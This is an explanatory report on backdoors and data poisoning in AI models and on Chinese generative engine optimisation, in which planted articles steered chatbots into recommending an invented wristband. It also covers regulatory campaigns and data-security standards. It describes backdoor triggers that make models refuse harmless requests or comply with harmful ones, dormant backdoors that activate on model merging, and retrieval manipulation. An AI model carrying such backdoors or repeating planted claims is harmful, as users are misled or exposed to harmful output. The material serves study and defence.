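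Comparing existing methods doesn't show how well a defence will work against an attacker who has studied it. Li Yuezun and his colleagues designed picture-specific triggers to get around the assumption behind Neural Cleanse, STRIP and pruning, and those defences failed. In theory, Anti-Backdoor Learning should be harder to evade, since an attacker who makes the model learn the backdoor more slowly also risks weakening it. But its developers didn't test it against such an attacker, and no other defence has clearly withstood one.

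### Backdoors in language models

Language models made downloading models riskier, because few organisations can train a large language model themselves. *Survey of Textual Backdoor Attack and Defense* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese review, identifies pre-trained models as the main target and gives spam filters and hate-speech detectors as examples of systems at risk. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) adds that an attacker can upload a poisoned dataset or a backdoored model and wait for others to build on it.

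*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 200 experiments on chatbots and other language models. Li Yige, who had earlier developed Anti-Backdoor Learning, led the work. The attacks tested had several goals. In "targeted refusal", the trigger makes the model decline a harmless request, which could quietly disable a customer-service system. In "jailbreaking", it makes the model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The table gives the average attack success rate of five data-poisoning attacks on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat.

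| Defence | Refusal | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.09% | 84.24% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 37.99% | 83.82% |
| Quantization (storing parameters less precisely) | 81.50% | 83.03% |
| Pruning | 27.20% | 85.66% |
| Changed decoding (how the model picks words) | 18.05% | 83.57% |
| CleanGen | 0.09% | 42.22% |
| CROW | 4.66% | 85.62% |

Li and colleagues' table of defences appears to give the wrong starting success rate for the jailbreaking attack. It lists 96.14 percent, which would mean that every defence helped at least a little. The five numbers behind that average are identical to those they report elsewhere for sentiment classification, so this looks like a copying mistake. Their jailbreaking results for the same model average 84.24 percent, which also fits their remark that some defences made the attack more successful. If 84.24 percent is correct, five of the six defences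 did practically nothing.

Li and colleagues suspect that extra training weakens the model's ordinary safety training along with the backdoor. A jailbreak may also be harder to spot in principle, because harmful answers vary with the question and read like any other helpful reply, whereas a refusal is nearly always the same sentence. These experiments used standard attacks that nobody had adapted to the defences, so even CleanGen's 0.09 percent is a best case.

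Larger models resist some attacks better than smaller ones, but not others. One method plants a backdoor by editing a few parameters and needs only 15 examples. It succeeded more than 90 percent of the time in every test on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but only 51 to 71 percent of the time on Llama-3-8B, which was 6 to 26 points above the rate without any trigger. Another attack inserts false steps into the worked examples in a user's prompt. It made the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 give the attacker's exact answer to school mathematics problems 8.6 percent of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter version 38.7 percent, because the attack works only if the model follows the examples closely. This attack does not change the model's parameters, so it is closer to prompt injection than to a backdoor as defined here. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an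 American programme for detecting backdoors, cites the benchmark as a sign that larger models may be more vulnerable to certain backdoors.

All the models in BackdoorLLM date from 2024 or earlier. The team planted its data-poisoning backdoors through fine-tuning that trains only a small number of parameters. A later benchmark, *ELBA-Bench* (2025), focuses on attacks that use this kind of fine-tuning and attacks that need no fine-tuning.

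### Merging two safe models into an unsafe one

Some developers skip the fine-tuning and merge existing models instead. Suppose several teams have adapted the same base model, with parameters θ₀, to different tasks. Subtracting θ₀ from a team's parameters gives the change τ that its training made. The simplest kind of merge adds these changes together, scaled by a number λ:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …)

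A merged model can combine, for example, one model's skill in mathematics with another's in programming, without further training. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers on Hugging Face have made more than 160 merged models from one version of Alibaba's Qwen alone.

*Merge Hijacking* (2025) presents a backdoor attack on language models that survives merging, although it also lists merging among the known ways to prevent backdoors. Merging had seemed to be a defence because the changes from honest models should dilute whatever an attacker has planted. In earlier attacks such as this one, the malicious model has a working backdoor before merging, which an inspector could find. Another group designed models that become dangerous only when merged, but the attacker has to control every model in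 the merge.

Chen and colleagues, from Zhejiang University and Alibaba's Tongyi Lab among others, describe an attack that needs only one malicious model, whose backdoor stays dormant until someone merges it with another model. On its own, the malicious model refuses harmful requests whether or not the trigger is present. As an invented example, suppose a model refuses a harmful request containing the trigger as long as its safety score is above zero, and a typical merge lowers that score by 2. A model without the backdoor might start at 10, drop to 8 and still refuse. The attacker trains a model to score only 1, so it refuses harmful requests and passes inspection, but the same merge lowers its score to −1 and it complies.

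They prove mathematically that such a model can exist, assuming that at least one possible merge shifts the parameters in the harmful direction. The proof doesn't show how often an ordinary merge would do so. They also report that their attack worked with various models and merging methods and evaded existing detectors, even though the attacker didn't know which detector the platform would use. The attack requires all the merged models to come from the same base. A developer therefore has to test the merged model again, even if every part of it has passed a security check. This is difficult because many existing detectors look for one fixed wrong output, and a harmful answer can take any form.

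### Who writes the papers, and the case for publishing them

Most of this work is international. Lyu Siwei of the University at Buffalo co-wrote the paper on picture-specific triggers. Grants with the prefix IIS, which the US National Science Foundation uses, supported his work on it, so American public money helped fund Chinese-led research on an attack. Anti-Backdoor Learning had co-authors at the universities of Copenhagen and Illinois, Deakin University in Australia and Sony AI. The NSFC and Shaanxi province funded it. By the time of BackdoorLLM, Li Yige was at Singapore Management University, and his co-author Ma Xingjun had moved from Deakin to Fudan University in Shanghai. The University of Melbourne also took part in that paper, and Fudan was the only mainland Chinese institution involved.

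BackdoorBench is the exception, because all ten of its authors, including the survey writer Shen Chao, worked in Shenzhen, Guangzhou or Xi'an. The 2026 merging paper has partners in Singapore and Hong Kong but none in Europe or America. These five papers are too few to show a trend.

One objection to this research is that it helps attackers. BackdoorBench lets anyone download poisoned datasets, models with backdoors, and the code used to make them, and the BackdoorLLM team has also released its code and data. Someone with modest skills could adapt these much more easily than they could invent an attack.

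Researchers give several reasons for publishing backdoor attacks. Gu and colleagues hoped that their attack would lead to tools for inspecting networks, like those programmers already have for ordinary software. That hope was at least partly justified, since Neural Cleanse and its successors appeared within a few years. The picture-specific triggers showed that the defences users relied on shared a weakness, which an attacker could have discovered privately. Wu and colleagues argue that without shared code nobody can tell whether a new defence is better than an old one. Chen and colleagues say they want developers to audit merged models.

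Attackers can also learn what to avoid from published defences, so keeping attacks secret would not solve the problem. Li and colleagues admitted in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* that others might use their findings to develop more advanced attacks, and said only that these would require new defences.

A researcher who finds a flaw in a browser usually tells its maker first and waits for a repair before publishing. This compromise is hard to apply to AI backdoors because no single company is responsible for model merging, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it. The argument for publishing is therefore strongest when defenders can act on the news immediately, for example by retesting a merged model. It is weaker for jailbreak backdoors, where the best defence in BackdoorLLM still let the attack succeed 42 percent of the time. There is little evidence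 of what criminals do with published backdoor code, so both sides of the debate over publishing are largely guessing about it.

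## A fake wristband and the campaign against AI poisoning

An attacker needs some access to a model or its training data to plant a backdoor, but may need only a web page to mislead a chatbot that searches the web. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means publishing content designed to make chatbots mention or recommend something. It grew out of search engine optimisation, which aims to move a website up the results on Google or Baidu. Much of GEO is ordinary marketing, but the same methods can promote a product that doesn't exist. The state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), showed this on 15 March 2026 in its annual World Consumer Rights Day programme, a prime-time show about companies that cheat their customers.

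*3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”*, on the news site Huanqiu (环球网), carries CCTV's own account. An industry insider helping the reporters bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimisation System on an e-commerce site. He invented a wristband, the Apollo-9, and entered features including "quantum-entanglement sensing" and a "black-hole" battery life. The software wrote more than a dozen promotional articles, with made-up customer feedback and a score that put the wristband first in its industry. It then posted two of them on accounts the insider had set up. Two hours later, he asked a chatbot, which CCTV did not name, what the Apollo-9 was like. The chatbot repeated the invented claims and said the wristband would suit older people and health enthusiasts. Its source was one of the articles from that morning.

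Over the next three days the insider used the software to publish 11 more articles: eight "expert reviews", two "industry rankings" and one "user review". He told the reporters that variety helps because it gives a chatbot several sources to check against each other. This time he asked chatbots to recommend a smart health wristband without naming one, and two models put the Apollo-9 near the top of their lists.

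The second result is more worrying because the wristband had to compete with real products in that question. By contrast, a search for the name "Apollo-9" could hardly find anything except the planted articles, since no genuine page described such a wristband. Some reports merged the two tests. For example, Cheng (2026) wrote in the China Daily article *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* that two models were recommending the product within hours.

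The Shanghai news site The Paper had published a similar test a day earlier, which Sing Tao Headline (星岛头条) describes in *AI植入广告︱百元可上生成式引擎推荐榜 虚假机构排名越名牌* (2026). A reporter gave a GEO vendor the details of an invented cosmetic clinic and paid 100 yuan (about $14) for a trial. Half a day later, a leading chatbot ranked the clinic first among reliable ones in a district of Wuxi and called it a 22-year-old local business. The reporter also posed as the maker of a heart supplement, which overtook brands such as Swisse in less than four hours. Answers about clinics in one district are probably easier to manipulate because few good pages cover the subject. The vendor thought a busier market such as Shanghai would take about a week.

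### A cheap and growing trade

Subscriptions to GEO services on Chinese shopping sites cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765) for three months, according to China Media Project. Websites charge tens of yuan to carry an article, and the operator of the Liqing system, whom CCTV identified only as Li, said some sites publish hundreds a day. According to an AI-generated summary of a Caixin Global article, shaping what chatbots tell investors about a company's earnings costs roughly 50,000 yuan a quarter.

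Li said that everyone in GEO was "poisoning", and that each company wanted to do it while hoping its rivals wouldn't. A company can also pay to damage a competitor. In Li's example, a chatbot recommends five or at most ten phone brands, so a manufacturer that can't get onto the list might spend a few million yuan to discredit one that is on it.

Estimates of the market's size are unreliable. In *315晚会曝光AI“投毒”灰产链，暴露大模型背后算法高危漏洞* (2026), Chen Guici (陈归辞) cites an estimate of more than 4.2 billion yuan for 2024, with annual growth of 38 percent, and another firm's forecast of more than 18 billion for 2026. Growing at 38 percent a year from the 2024 estimate, the market would reach only about 8 billion in 2026.

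### From a planted page to a chatbot's answer

A chatbot with web search typically answers in four steps. It turns the user's question into search terms. A search system returns a list of pages, ranked by how well they match, how recent they are and how much the system trusts the site. The software then copies passages from a few of the top pages into the model's input, next to the question. Finally, the model writes an answer that fits everything in that input. In symbols, it draws the answer y from

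p(y | q, d₁, …, dₖ; θ)

where q is the question, d₁ to dₖ are the retrieved passages and θ stands for the model's parameters. Data poisoning and backdoors change θ. The Apollo-9 articles changed only the passages, which makes this a case of retrieval manipulation. With web search turned off, the model would have had nothing to say about the wristband, whereas a poisoned model gives its bad answers with or without a search. The timing points the same way, since no company collects new data, retrains a large model and releases it within two hours.

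The model usually has little to check the passages against. It cannot reliably tell whether five websites agree because a claim is true or because one vendor wrote all five pages. GEO vendors also make their pages easy to extract from by putting the conclusion first, numbering their points and citing authorities.

Only a few pages reach the model, which also helps the attacker. In *GEO火了，流量革命近了* (2026), Yu Gu (雨谷) asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend a 75-inch television.

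| Chatbot | Sources cited | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 6 | Sohu 4, Bilibili 2 |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 9 | Toutiao 4, Douyin 3, others 2 |
| DeepSeek | 10 | a home-appliance site 3, ITHome 2, others 5 |

The four Sohu articles had nearly identical titles and openings, and three came from a single account, which therefore supplied half of Qwen's six sources. This was a single question in January 2026, and the sources would differ for another, but it shows that a planted page can be one of only six sources for an answer, rather than one of billions of pages in a training set.

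The Caixin summary supports its warning about GEO with Anthropic's finding that 250 malicious documents can distort a model. That number comes from experiments on training data by Souly and colleagues. It doesn't measure the risk in retrieval, where one article can be enough, as the Apollo-9 showed.

The two kinds of attack can overlap. Developers may later collect the planted pages as training text, which turns retrieval manipulation into data poisoning. Chen Guici reports that some vendors also hide malicious instructions in a page's code, which is prompt injection. China Media Project describes AI poisoning in general as working through hidden instructions, but CCTV's account of the Apollo-9 mentions only ordinary articles. In *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), Lian Yunbo, an AI specialist at a government-backed telecoms institute, told Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报) that he wouldn't put all these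 cases "in the same basket". He compared GEO to giving the model a doctored reference library, and thought that "brainwashing", a word vendors like to use, needed quotation marks.

The companies' replies to CCTV took advantage of this distinction. ByteDance said that Doubao was unaffected, and Alibaba said that such methods did not affect Qwen's core reasoning. Alibaba's statement may well be true, but retrieval manipulation gives the model false premises without changing its reasoning. *315晚會打假／AI大模型遭「投毒」 付費洗腦成灰色產業鏈*, in World Journal (世界新聞網), quotes a more candid answer from DeepSeek, which admitted that it could be affected "as an AI model" but called the risk manageable. The wording suggests that the reply came from the chatbot rather than a spokesperson.

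### What the Ministry of State Security calls poisoning

At first, the MSS used the term in its technical sense. In November 2023 it defined data poisoning as "adding malicious data into the training data of AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *China's spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology* (2023). The ministry worried that this could cause accidents with smart cars or let propaganda spread "negative thoughts" unnoticed. Its August 2025 warning, which included the 0.01 percent figure, was also mainly about training data. In December 2025 it warned of models "systematically biased toward Western perspectives", a bias that a model can acquire from ordinary English-language text without an attacker.

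On 21 April 2026, five weeks after the CCTV programme, the ministry published its broadest account so far. The Taiwanese news site United Daily News (聯合新聞網) summarises it in *陸國安部警惕「AI投毒」 實施意識形態滲透*. The ministry again defined data poisoning as an attack on training data, but listed three "types" that go well beyond that definition.

| The ministry's type | What it covers | Usual technical name |
|---|---|---|
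| Pollution at the source | GEO articles that models pick up in training or through search | data poisoning and retrieval manipulation |
| Model poisoning | hidden instructions, planted through fine-tuning, plug-ins or altered interfaces, that certain words set off | mostly backdoors |
| A growing supply chain | software, account registration, bulk posting, fake ratings | none; this is the trade behind the attacks |

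The ministry also listed three harms. The first was to political and ideological security, because hostile foreign forces might use GEO to spread political rumours and smear the Party and government. The second was to data security, because false statistics could lead officials and companies to make bad decisions. The third was to the public, who might buy dangerous medicines or lose money on bad investments.

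CCTV and The Paper had demonstrated only the last of these. The post, as reported, says that foreign forces may exploit the trade but gives no example. The idea is plausible, though. The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning* (2025) reports that analysts at NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, found that a network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda was influencing popular chatbots.

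As a remedy, the ministry told AI operators to check where their data comes from and keep it traceable. Checking only the training data would not have helped with the Apollo-9. Operators would also have to do the same for the pages a chatbot finds during a search, within about a second.

### Nine datasets

On 30 April 2026 the CAC announced a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) mentions disinformation, harm to minors, distorted versions of classic literature and the security of training datasets. The campaign had two phases with seven targets each. Data poisoning was fourth on the first phase's list, and HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* describes it as tampering with training data. Data poisoning was a new target, according to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security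 risks* (2026), although the CAC had run a similar campaign the year before.

The state news agency's website published the results of both phases, in Xinhuanet's (新华网) *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) and in a September notice, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (新华网, 2026).

| What the authorities removed or penalised | First phase, reported 6 July | Second phase, reported 2 September |
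|---|---|---|
| Websites, apps and other AI products | over 14,000 | over 2,400 |
| Items of content | over 6 million | over 5.6 million |
| Accounts | over 26,000 | over 49,000 |
| AI-related goods on sale | over 1,300 | not given |
| Open datasets | 9 | not given |

The CAC did not report how many of these cases involved poisoning. The nine datasets are the only entry that clearly concerns training data, and the notice doesn't name them or explain what was wrong with them. They may have contained planted falsehoods, but they could equally have contained pirated books, personal data or banned political content. The notice also doesn't say whether the goods on sale included GEO software, which would be more relevant to the Apollo-9.

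Some local measures dealt with poisoning directly. Jiangsu province opened a reporting channel that accepted complaints about it, and Zhejiang told companies to test their models more often. DeepSeek added programs that look for anomalies while it collects and prepares data. These may help with poisoned training data, but they don't check pages planted after the data is collected. Poisoning was not among the seven kinds of violation that the CAC described in September, which ranged from impersonating celebrities with AI to violent cartoons for children.

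The GEO trade survived the CCTV programme. In late June, Beijing Youth Daily found that the programme had made GEO better known, and that vendors who used to sell influence over chatbots' answers now described their service as "source management" and more accurate brand recognition. A typical vendor asks chatbots the same questions before and after the work, and considers the job basically done if the client's brand now appears. Many of the customers sell health products, therapeutic devices or cosmetics, which have high margins and loose standards.

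### Thirty questions instead of one

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so a single before-and-after test proves little, whether a vendor or a journalist runs it. The China Association of Commercial Advertising addressed this problem in a voluntary five-part GEO standard, issued between 9 and 14 September 2026. According to the American trade publication Search Engine Journal, the parts cover definitions, the grading of vendors, pricing and measurement, trustworthy content, and compliance. The drafters include the marketing company Mininglamp, the French advertising group Publicis, the security company 360, and Sohu, the site that supplied four of Qwen's six articles about televisions.

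The standard requires at least 30 runs of a question for each result that a vendor reports. If a brand really appears in a share p of all answers, and someone asks n times independently, the typical error in the measured share is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The table compares this formula with the figures that the standard gives for a brand with a true share of 50 percent.

| Runs | Typical error in the standard | Typical error by the formula |
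|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±24 points | ±22 points |
| 10 | ±16 points | ±16 points |
| 30 | ±8 points | ±9 points |
| 100 | ±2 points | ±5 points |

Search Engine Journal noticed that the standard is too optimistic about large samples. Even the formula may be too optimistic, because it assumes the answers are independent, but 30 answers from one afternoon may all draw on the same few web pages. With five runs, a brand that appears in half of all answers will score 20 percent or less almost one time in five by chance.

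Another rule excludes questions that name the brand, since the answer will almost always mention it. That rule would exclude the first Apollo-9 test but not the second. However, CCTV didn't report how many models the insider asked in the second test or how many times he asked them. If he asked ten models once each, and each had a 20 percent chance of recommending the wristband, he would get two recommendations on average. If he asked only two models, the true rate is probably much higher.

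Other figures in the debate are no better measurements. In their sales pitches, vendors who work for listed companies guarantee that 80 to 90 percent of investors who ask a chatbot about earnings will see the client's version. In September 2025 a Chinese newspaper's research institute tested ten AI tools, including DeepSeek, Kimi and Doubao. Chen Guici reports that several kept recommending the same brands, cited overlapping sources and in some cases relied on shopping-site promotions with a purchase link at the end. The test shows that commercial content reaches chatbots' answers, but it didn't measure how often deliberately planted falsehoods do. To measure that, researchers would have to plant harmless fictions on a range of subjects and ask each chatbot the same questions, without naming any brand, at least 30 times.

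The standard also forbids vendors to promise "absolute control of model output" and requires every contract to include a list of things the vendor cannot promise. One vendor had told CCTV that his company could get a client into the top three on any platform. The rule's effect on such claims depends on whether clients insist on it, and a client who wants to cheat has no reason to. The industry had made earlier promises through a joint initiative that fourteen GEO companies launched in November 2025 and a safety pledge that ten firms signed in February 2026, weeks before the broadcast.

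### Where promotion ends

Lawyers disagree about how much new law China needs. Shen Cheng, a partner at the law firm JunHe, told Chen Guici in March that no rule made clear whether feeding content to a chatbot counts as advertising. He compared this to paid search results before the death of Wei Zexi, a student with a rare cancer. Wei had found a hospital near the top of Baidu's results and spent almost 200,000 yuan on an outdated treatment. After that case, regulators classified paid search results as advertising and required them to be labeled. Song Xiangqing, of a national business association, wanted a new law against deliberately polluting AI's data sources.

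In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (2026), Chen Bing (陈兵) and Zhu Jiayi (朱家熠), competition-law specialists at Nankai University, argue that existing law covers the worst cases. They say a company may publish true, checkable information as often as it likes, even if this makes chatbots recommend the company, but that invented rankings, scores and expert reviews are false advertising or unfair competition. A regulator doesn't have to prove that a chatbot repeated them or that anyone believed them, so the randomness of chatbots' answers is no defence. On this view, commercial articles like those for the Apollo-9 would be illegal even if every chatbot ignored them.

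A charge of sabotaging the chatbot itself would be harder to prove. Chen and Zhu point out that a chatbot can quote a false page without its service being disrupted in the legal sense. An investigator would need repeated tests over time, publication records and signs of abnormal citation to link a vendor's articles to a change in the chatbot's answers.

Their hardest case is a campaign in which no single article is clearly false. A leading vendor that presented itself as law-abiding told Chen Guici that it could bury complaints such as "slow customer service" under a mass of positive articles. If the praise is true, it is hard to say what the vendor has done wrong, yet someone who asks a chatbot about the company will get a misleading answer. Chen and Zhu would judge the campaign by its overall effect, but they concede that this depends on the evidence and on which provision applies.

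They would place most of the liability on the client who orders fake rankings, and some on a vendor who knowingly writes them. A chatbot's operator is not automatically responsible for everything the chatbot quotes, but the operator must deal with illegal content it discovers. Deleting the original article isn't enough, because copies on other sites can keep the claim in circulation.

### Fraud prevention or political control?

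Officials present the campaign against AI poisoning as protection from fraud and foreign infiltration. China Media Project accepts that consumers face real harm, but argues that the Party has added the term to its vocabulary of ideological threats. Four days before the broadcast, Miao Wei, a senior member of China's national advisory body, warned in a *People's Daily* article of both "model poisoning" and "value infiltration", a phrase associated with hostile Western forces. In November, a journal under the same newspaper had linked data poisoning to attacks by such forces. Chinese officials have long described unwelcome speech as contamination, for example in campaigns to "purify" the internet and in warnings about "toxic idol worship" among young fans.

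China Media Project concludes that Miao's article and the CCTV consumer programme were part of a campaign coordinated from the top. The timing is weak evidence for this, because the programme has a fixed date and Chinese politicians publish many policy articles in March, when the national legislature meets. The word "poisoning" is also weak evidence, because computer scientists abroad coined the term. INSS, an Israeli security institute, also uses the term broadly, counting tampering with the "knowledge repositories" that AI systems consult as data poisoning.

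The proposed remedies support the political reading better. Song wanted a "white list" of trusted sources, and the experts in Chen Guici's article wanted chatbots to give more weight to licensed, authoritative ones. Either measure would probably have kept the Apollo-9 out of the answers, since its reviews came from personal accounts. But the state decides which news organisations get a licence, and a chatbot that favours them on wristbands will probably favour them on protests too, unless its developer deliberately separates the two. A white list might not keep out the marketing either. When Yu Gu asked for good GEO companies, the answers drew on established news sites and one under the national planning agency, but the ratings came from rankings that nobody could verify.

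The CAC's campaign fits both readings. Its September notice describes accounts that used AI to mislead elderly people and to sell goods with celebrities' faces, which any consumer agency would want to stop. It also describes accounts that changed the heroes of *Journey to the West* into different characters, which doesn't harm consumers.

Some in China see influencing foreign chatbots as an opportunity. Two days before the CCTV programme, a journal under the Party's Central Committee published an article by Gao Huimin, a lecturer in Beijing, on using algorithms and datasets to spread the Party's message abroad more effectively. In the newsletter *WeChat's OpenClaw Scales the Great Firewall; Silicon Valley Builds Off Kimi*, China Media Project researcher Colville interprets the article as a proposal to poison the world's AI models in the name of "de-biasing" them.

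## Security rules for training data and models

Two national standards give a better idea of what Chinese developers should look for in their training data than the CAC's notice about the nine datasets. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) issued both on 25 April 2025, effective 1 November, and TC260 managed the drafting. The data standard, *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), covers pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of general data, and the fine-tuning that follows. The service standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), also covers the finished product, including a chatbot's answers and its complaints procedure.

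### From draft to final text

The service standard is based on a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024, according to CSET, which translated the standard. A draft of the data standard, SAMR and SAC's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), was ready by 28 March 2024. Its references include a TC260 document on generative AI services. The table compares that draft with the final data standard.

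| Point | Draft, March 2024 | Final text, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful content allowed in a source | no limit | 5% |
| Sources for each type of data | several | at least two, each supplying at least 1% |
| Sample checked by hand | 4,000 items, 96% free of prohibited content | the same |
| Sample checked by software | 10% of the data, 98% free of prohibited content | the same |
| Items checked for a record of their origin | 100 per type of source | 1,000 per type of source |
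| Data poisoning | listed as a risk, with no specific check | an optional check |

The final service standard keeps the main sampling figures and the 5 percent limit, but it requires a separate sample of 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images.

Some of the researchers who attack models helped write these rules. The drafters of the data standard include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Institute of Technology and RealAI, the company that unlocked phones with printed glasses, as well as Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei's cloud business. The drafters of the service standard include DeepSeek, Fudan University and Zhejiang University, whose researchers Ren Kui and Qin Zhan have published on adversarial attacks.

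Neither list shows who proposed which clause, but the data standard's clause on poisoning follows the research literature closely. It distinguishes between attackers who add many mislabelled or irrelevant items to make a model worse in general, and attackers who add items with a particular feature so that the model gets particular inputs wrong. A yellow square on a stop sign would be such a feature.

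### What a developer has to check

A company that wants to train a chatbot on posts from an online forum must first take a random sample of the forum's content. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains what CSET translates as "illegal and unhealthy information", the company must not collect the posts. If the forum passes, the company collects the posts and takes another sample, subject to the same 5 percent limit, because the content may have changed or the first sample may have been unrepresentative.

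The company must also respect any notice on the site that forbids automated collection. It records the web address of every post it keeps. It needs a licence or contract to use data from other organisations, and its own users' authorisation to use their data. It must combine any foreign material with a "reasonable" proportion of Chinese material, but neither standard gives a number for this.

The 1 percent minimum for each source is hard to apply to the open web. If every source of Chinese text has to supply at least 1 percent of it, there can be no more than 100 sources. The service standard counts either a domain name or an open dataset as a source. A developer who treated each website as a source would have to give up nearly all of the web, including the small sites that an attacker is most likely to buy. Treating a whole collection of web pages as one source is much easier, and the data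 standard's assessment method seems to allow this, since it mentions the minimum in connection with open datasets. But the 5 percent limit then applies to the collection's average, which one bad website barely changes.

Next, the company filters all of its data for unlawful content, usually with lists of forbidden keywords, classification models and manual spot checks. According to an appendix to the service standard, the keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries, and the company should update it weekly. The samples of 4,000 items and 10 percent of the data come after this filtering, so they measure what it missed.

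A finished chatbot must also pass a test of its answers. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of prohibited content. The company also tests refusals with at least 300 questions that the chatbot should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and national image, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question.

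### Forbidden content and deliberate attacks

An appendix to the service standard lists 31 risks, and content that involves any of them is prohibited in the answer test. The first is incitement to subvert state power, and others include pornography, ethnic discrimination, copyright infringement, defamation and breaches of privacy. In training data, 29 of the risks count as unlawful content. The other two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance. None of the 31 is an attack on a model, although planted rumours could fall under "false and harmful information".

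The requirements that address attacks are in other parts of the standards. The table, based on the final texts, lists them alongside the tests for prohibited content.

| Check | Target | Wording | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of each source | unlawful content | "shall" | no more than 5% |
| 4,000 items read by hand | prohibited content | needed to pass | at least 96% clean |
| 10% of data read by software | prohibited content | needed to pass | at least 98% clean |
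| Chatbot's answers | prohibited content | "shall" | at least 90% clean |
| Poisoned training data | attacks | "should", optional in assessment | none |
| Backdoors in the model | attacks | "shall" | none |
| Malicious inputs | attacks | "shall" | none |

The rules attach a number to every content check but to none of the checks for attacks. One reason may be the effort required. An inspector who spends a minute on each item can read 4,000 items in about 67 hours. To set a pass mark for backdoors, a regulator would need a test that reliably finds them, and researchers haven't produced one.

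The rules are weakest on poisoned data. Under the data standard, developers "should" test for it and repair or remove what they find, and an assessor may skip the item. Developers must, however, assess whether their data is authentic. An authenticity check might catch invented medical records, but it would be less useful against a backdoor whose poisoned documents make no factual claims.

The rules for fine-tuning data are stricter. If the data concerns a specialised field, the developer must check for false, misleading, invented or altered content and deal with it. This is more realistic than checking a pre-training dataset, because fine-tuning sets are usually much smaller and specialists can read a large part of them. A developer who fine-tunes on another model's output must also record the provider, the version and the date, and check for invented facts. That check addresses the "recursive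 pollution" that the MSS warned about.

The service standard requires regular inspection for backdoors and suggests fine-tuning and machine unlearning as remedies. Anti-Backdoor Learning supports unlearning, at least for image classifiers. Fine-tuning is a doubtful remedy for jailbreak backdoors, which it barely weakened in the BackdoorLLM experiments. The assessment method is also undemanding, since an assessor looks for a technical plan and records showing that the developer carried out an inspection and dealt with the results. A company could pass by running a poor detector, finding nothing and filing the record. The test of the chatbot's answers would not reveal a backdoor either, unless one of the questions happened to contain the trigger.

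The service standard also requires developers to monitor inputs for injection, data theft and adversarial attacks. An assessor again checks plans and logs, and nobody has to report an attack success rate.

Some of the rules written for other purposes would help against attackers. The person who labels data cannot also review the labels, so one dishonest employee would find it harder to mislabel stop signs. Developers also have to mark each batch of training data and keep the batches separate. If a website turns out to have supplied poisoned data, they can use these marks and the recorded web addresses to find everything that came from it. They would still have to retrain the model or otherwise remove the effects of the poisoned data.

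A note in the service standard is relevant to the bought domains that Carlini and colleagues studied. If a dataset is only a list of web addresses, developers must treat whatever they download from them as data they collected themselves. They must therefore record the source and time of each download and sample the files for unlawful content. Sampling would probably catch an attacker who fills expired domains with pornography, but not one who posts slightly altered photographs of road signs. Cryptographic hashes could catch both if the dataset's maintainer has published them, but the note does not require developers to use them.

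The rules for third-party models are limited. A company has to give users summary information about the models behind its service, and it "should" disclose which foundation model it uses. These disclosures do little to help a company that downloads an open-weight model and adapts it. It usually can't sample the original training data, because the original developer hasn't released it. It can test the model's answers and look for backdoors, but the checks with the most detailed numerical requirements apply only to the material it added.

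### Finding 250 documents with a sample of 4,000

An invented example shows what the manual sample can detect. A developer has 100 million training documents, and an attacker has slipped in 250 poisoned ones, the number that planted a simple backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. An inspector draws 4,000 documents at random. The expected number of poisoned documents in the sample is

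4,000 × 250 / 100,000,000 = 0.01

and the chance of drawing at least one is

1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^4,000 ≈ 0.00995

or about 1 percent. Even then the dataset would pass, because a 96 percent pass mark allows 160 bad items among the 4,000. A careful inspector would investigate a single strange document anyway, but the pass mark doesn't depend on it. To push the average sample above the limit with poison alone, an attacker would need more than 4 million documents, all of them recognisably bad.

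The sample is much better at its intended job, which is to estimate how much of a dataset is prohibited.

| True share of bad documents | Expected in the sample | Chance that the dataset passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | about 0.2% |
| 4% | 160 | about half |
| 3% | 120 | more than 99.9% |
| 0.00025% (the 250 documents) | 0.01 | practically certain |

A sample of 4,000 is therefore large enough to distinguish a dataset with 3 percent prohibited content from one with 5 percent, and a sample of 40,000 would add little.

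The sample checked by software covers 10 million of the 100 million documents, so it would almost certainly include some of the 250 poisoned ones, and on average about 25. The earlier filter processes the whole dataset, including all 250. The poison would go undetected only if the software failed to recognise it. Software that looks for prohibited content probably would fail, because the documents that Souly and colleagues planted needed no forbidden words. The filter would have a better chance against poison that is itself forbidden, such as sample answers to harmful requests.

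The 1 percent figure therefore applies only to the manual sample. A developer who also runs the optional poisoning check and inspects the model for backdoors has two more chances to find the attack.

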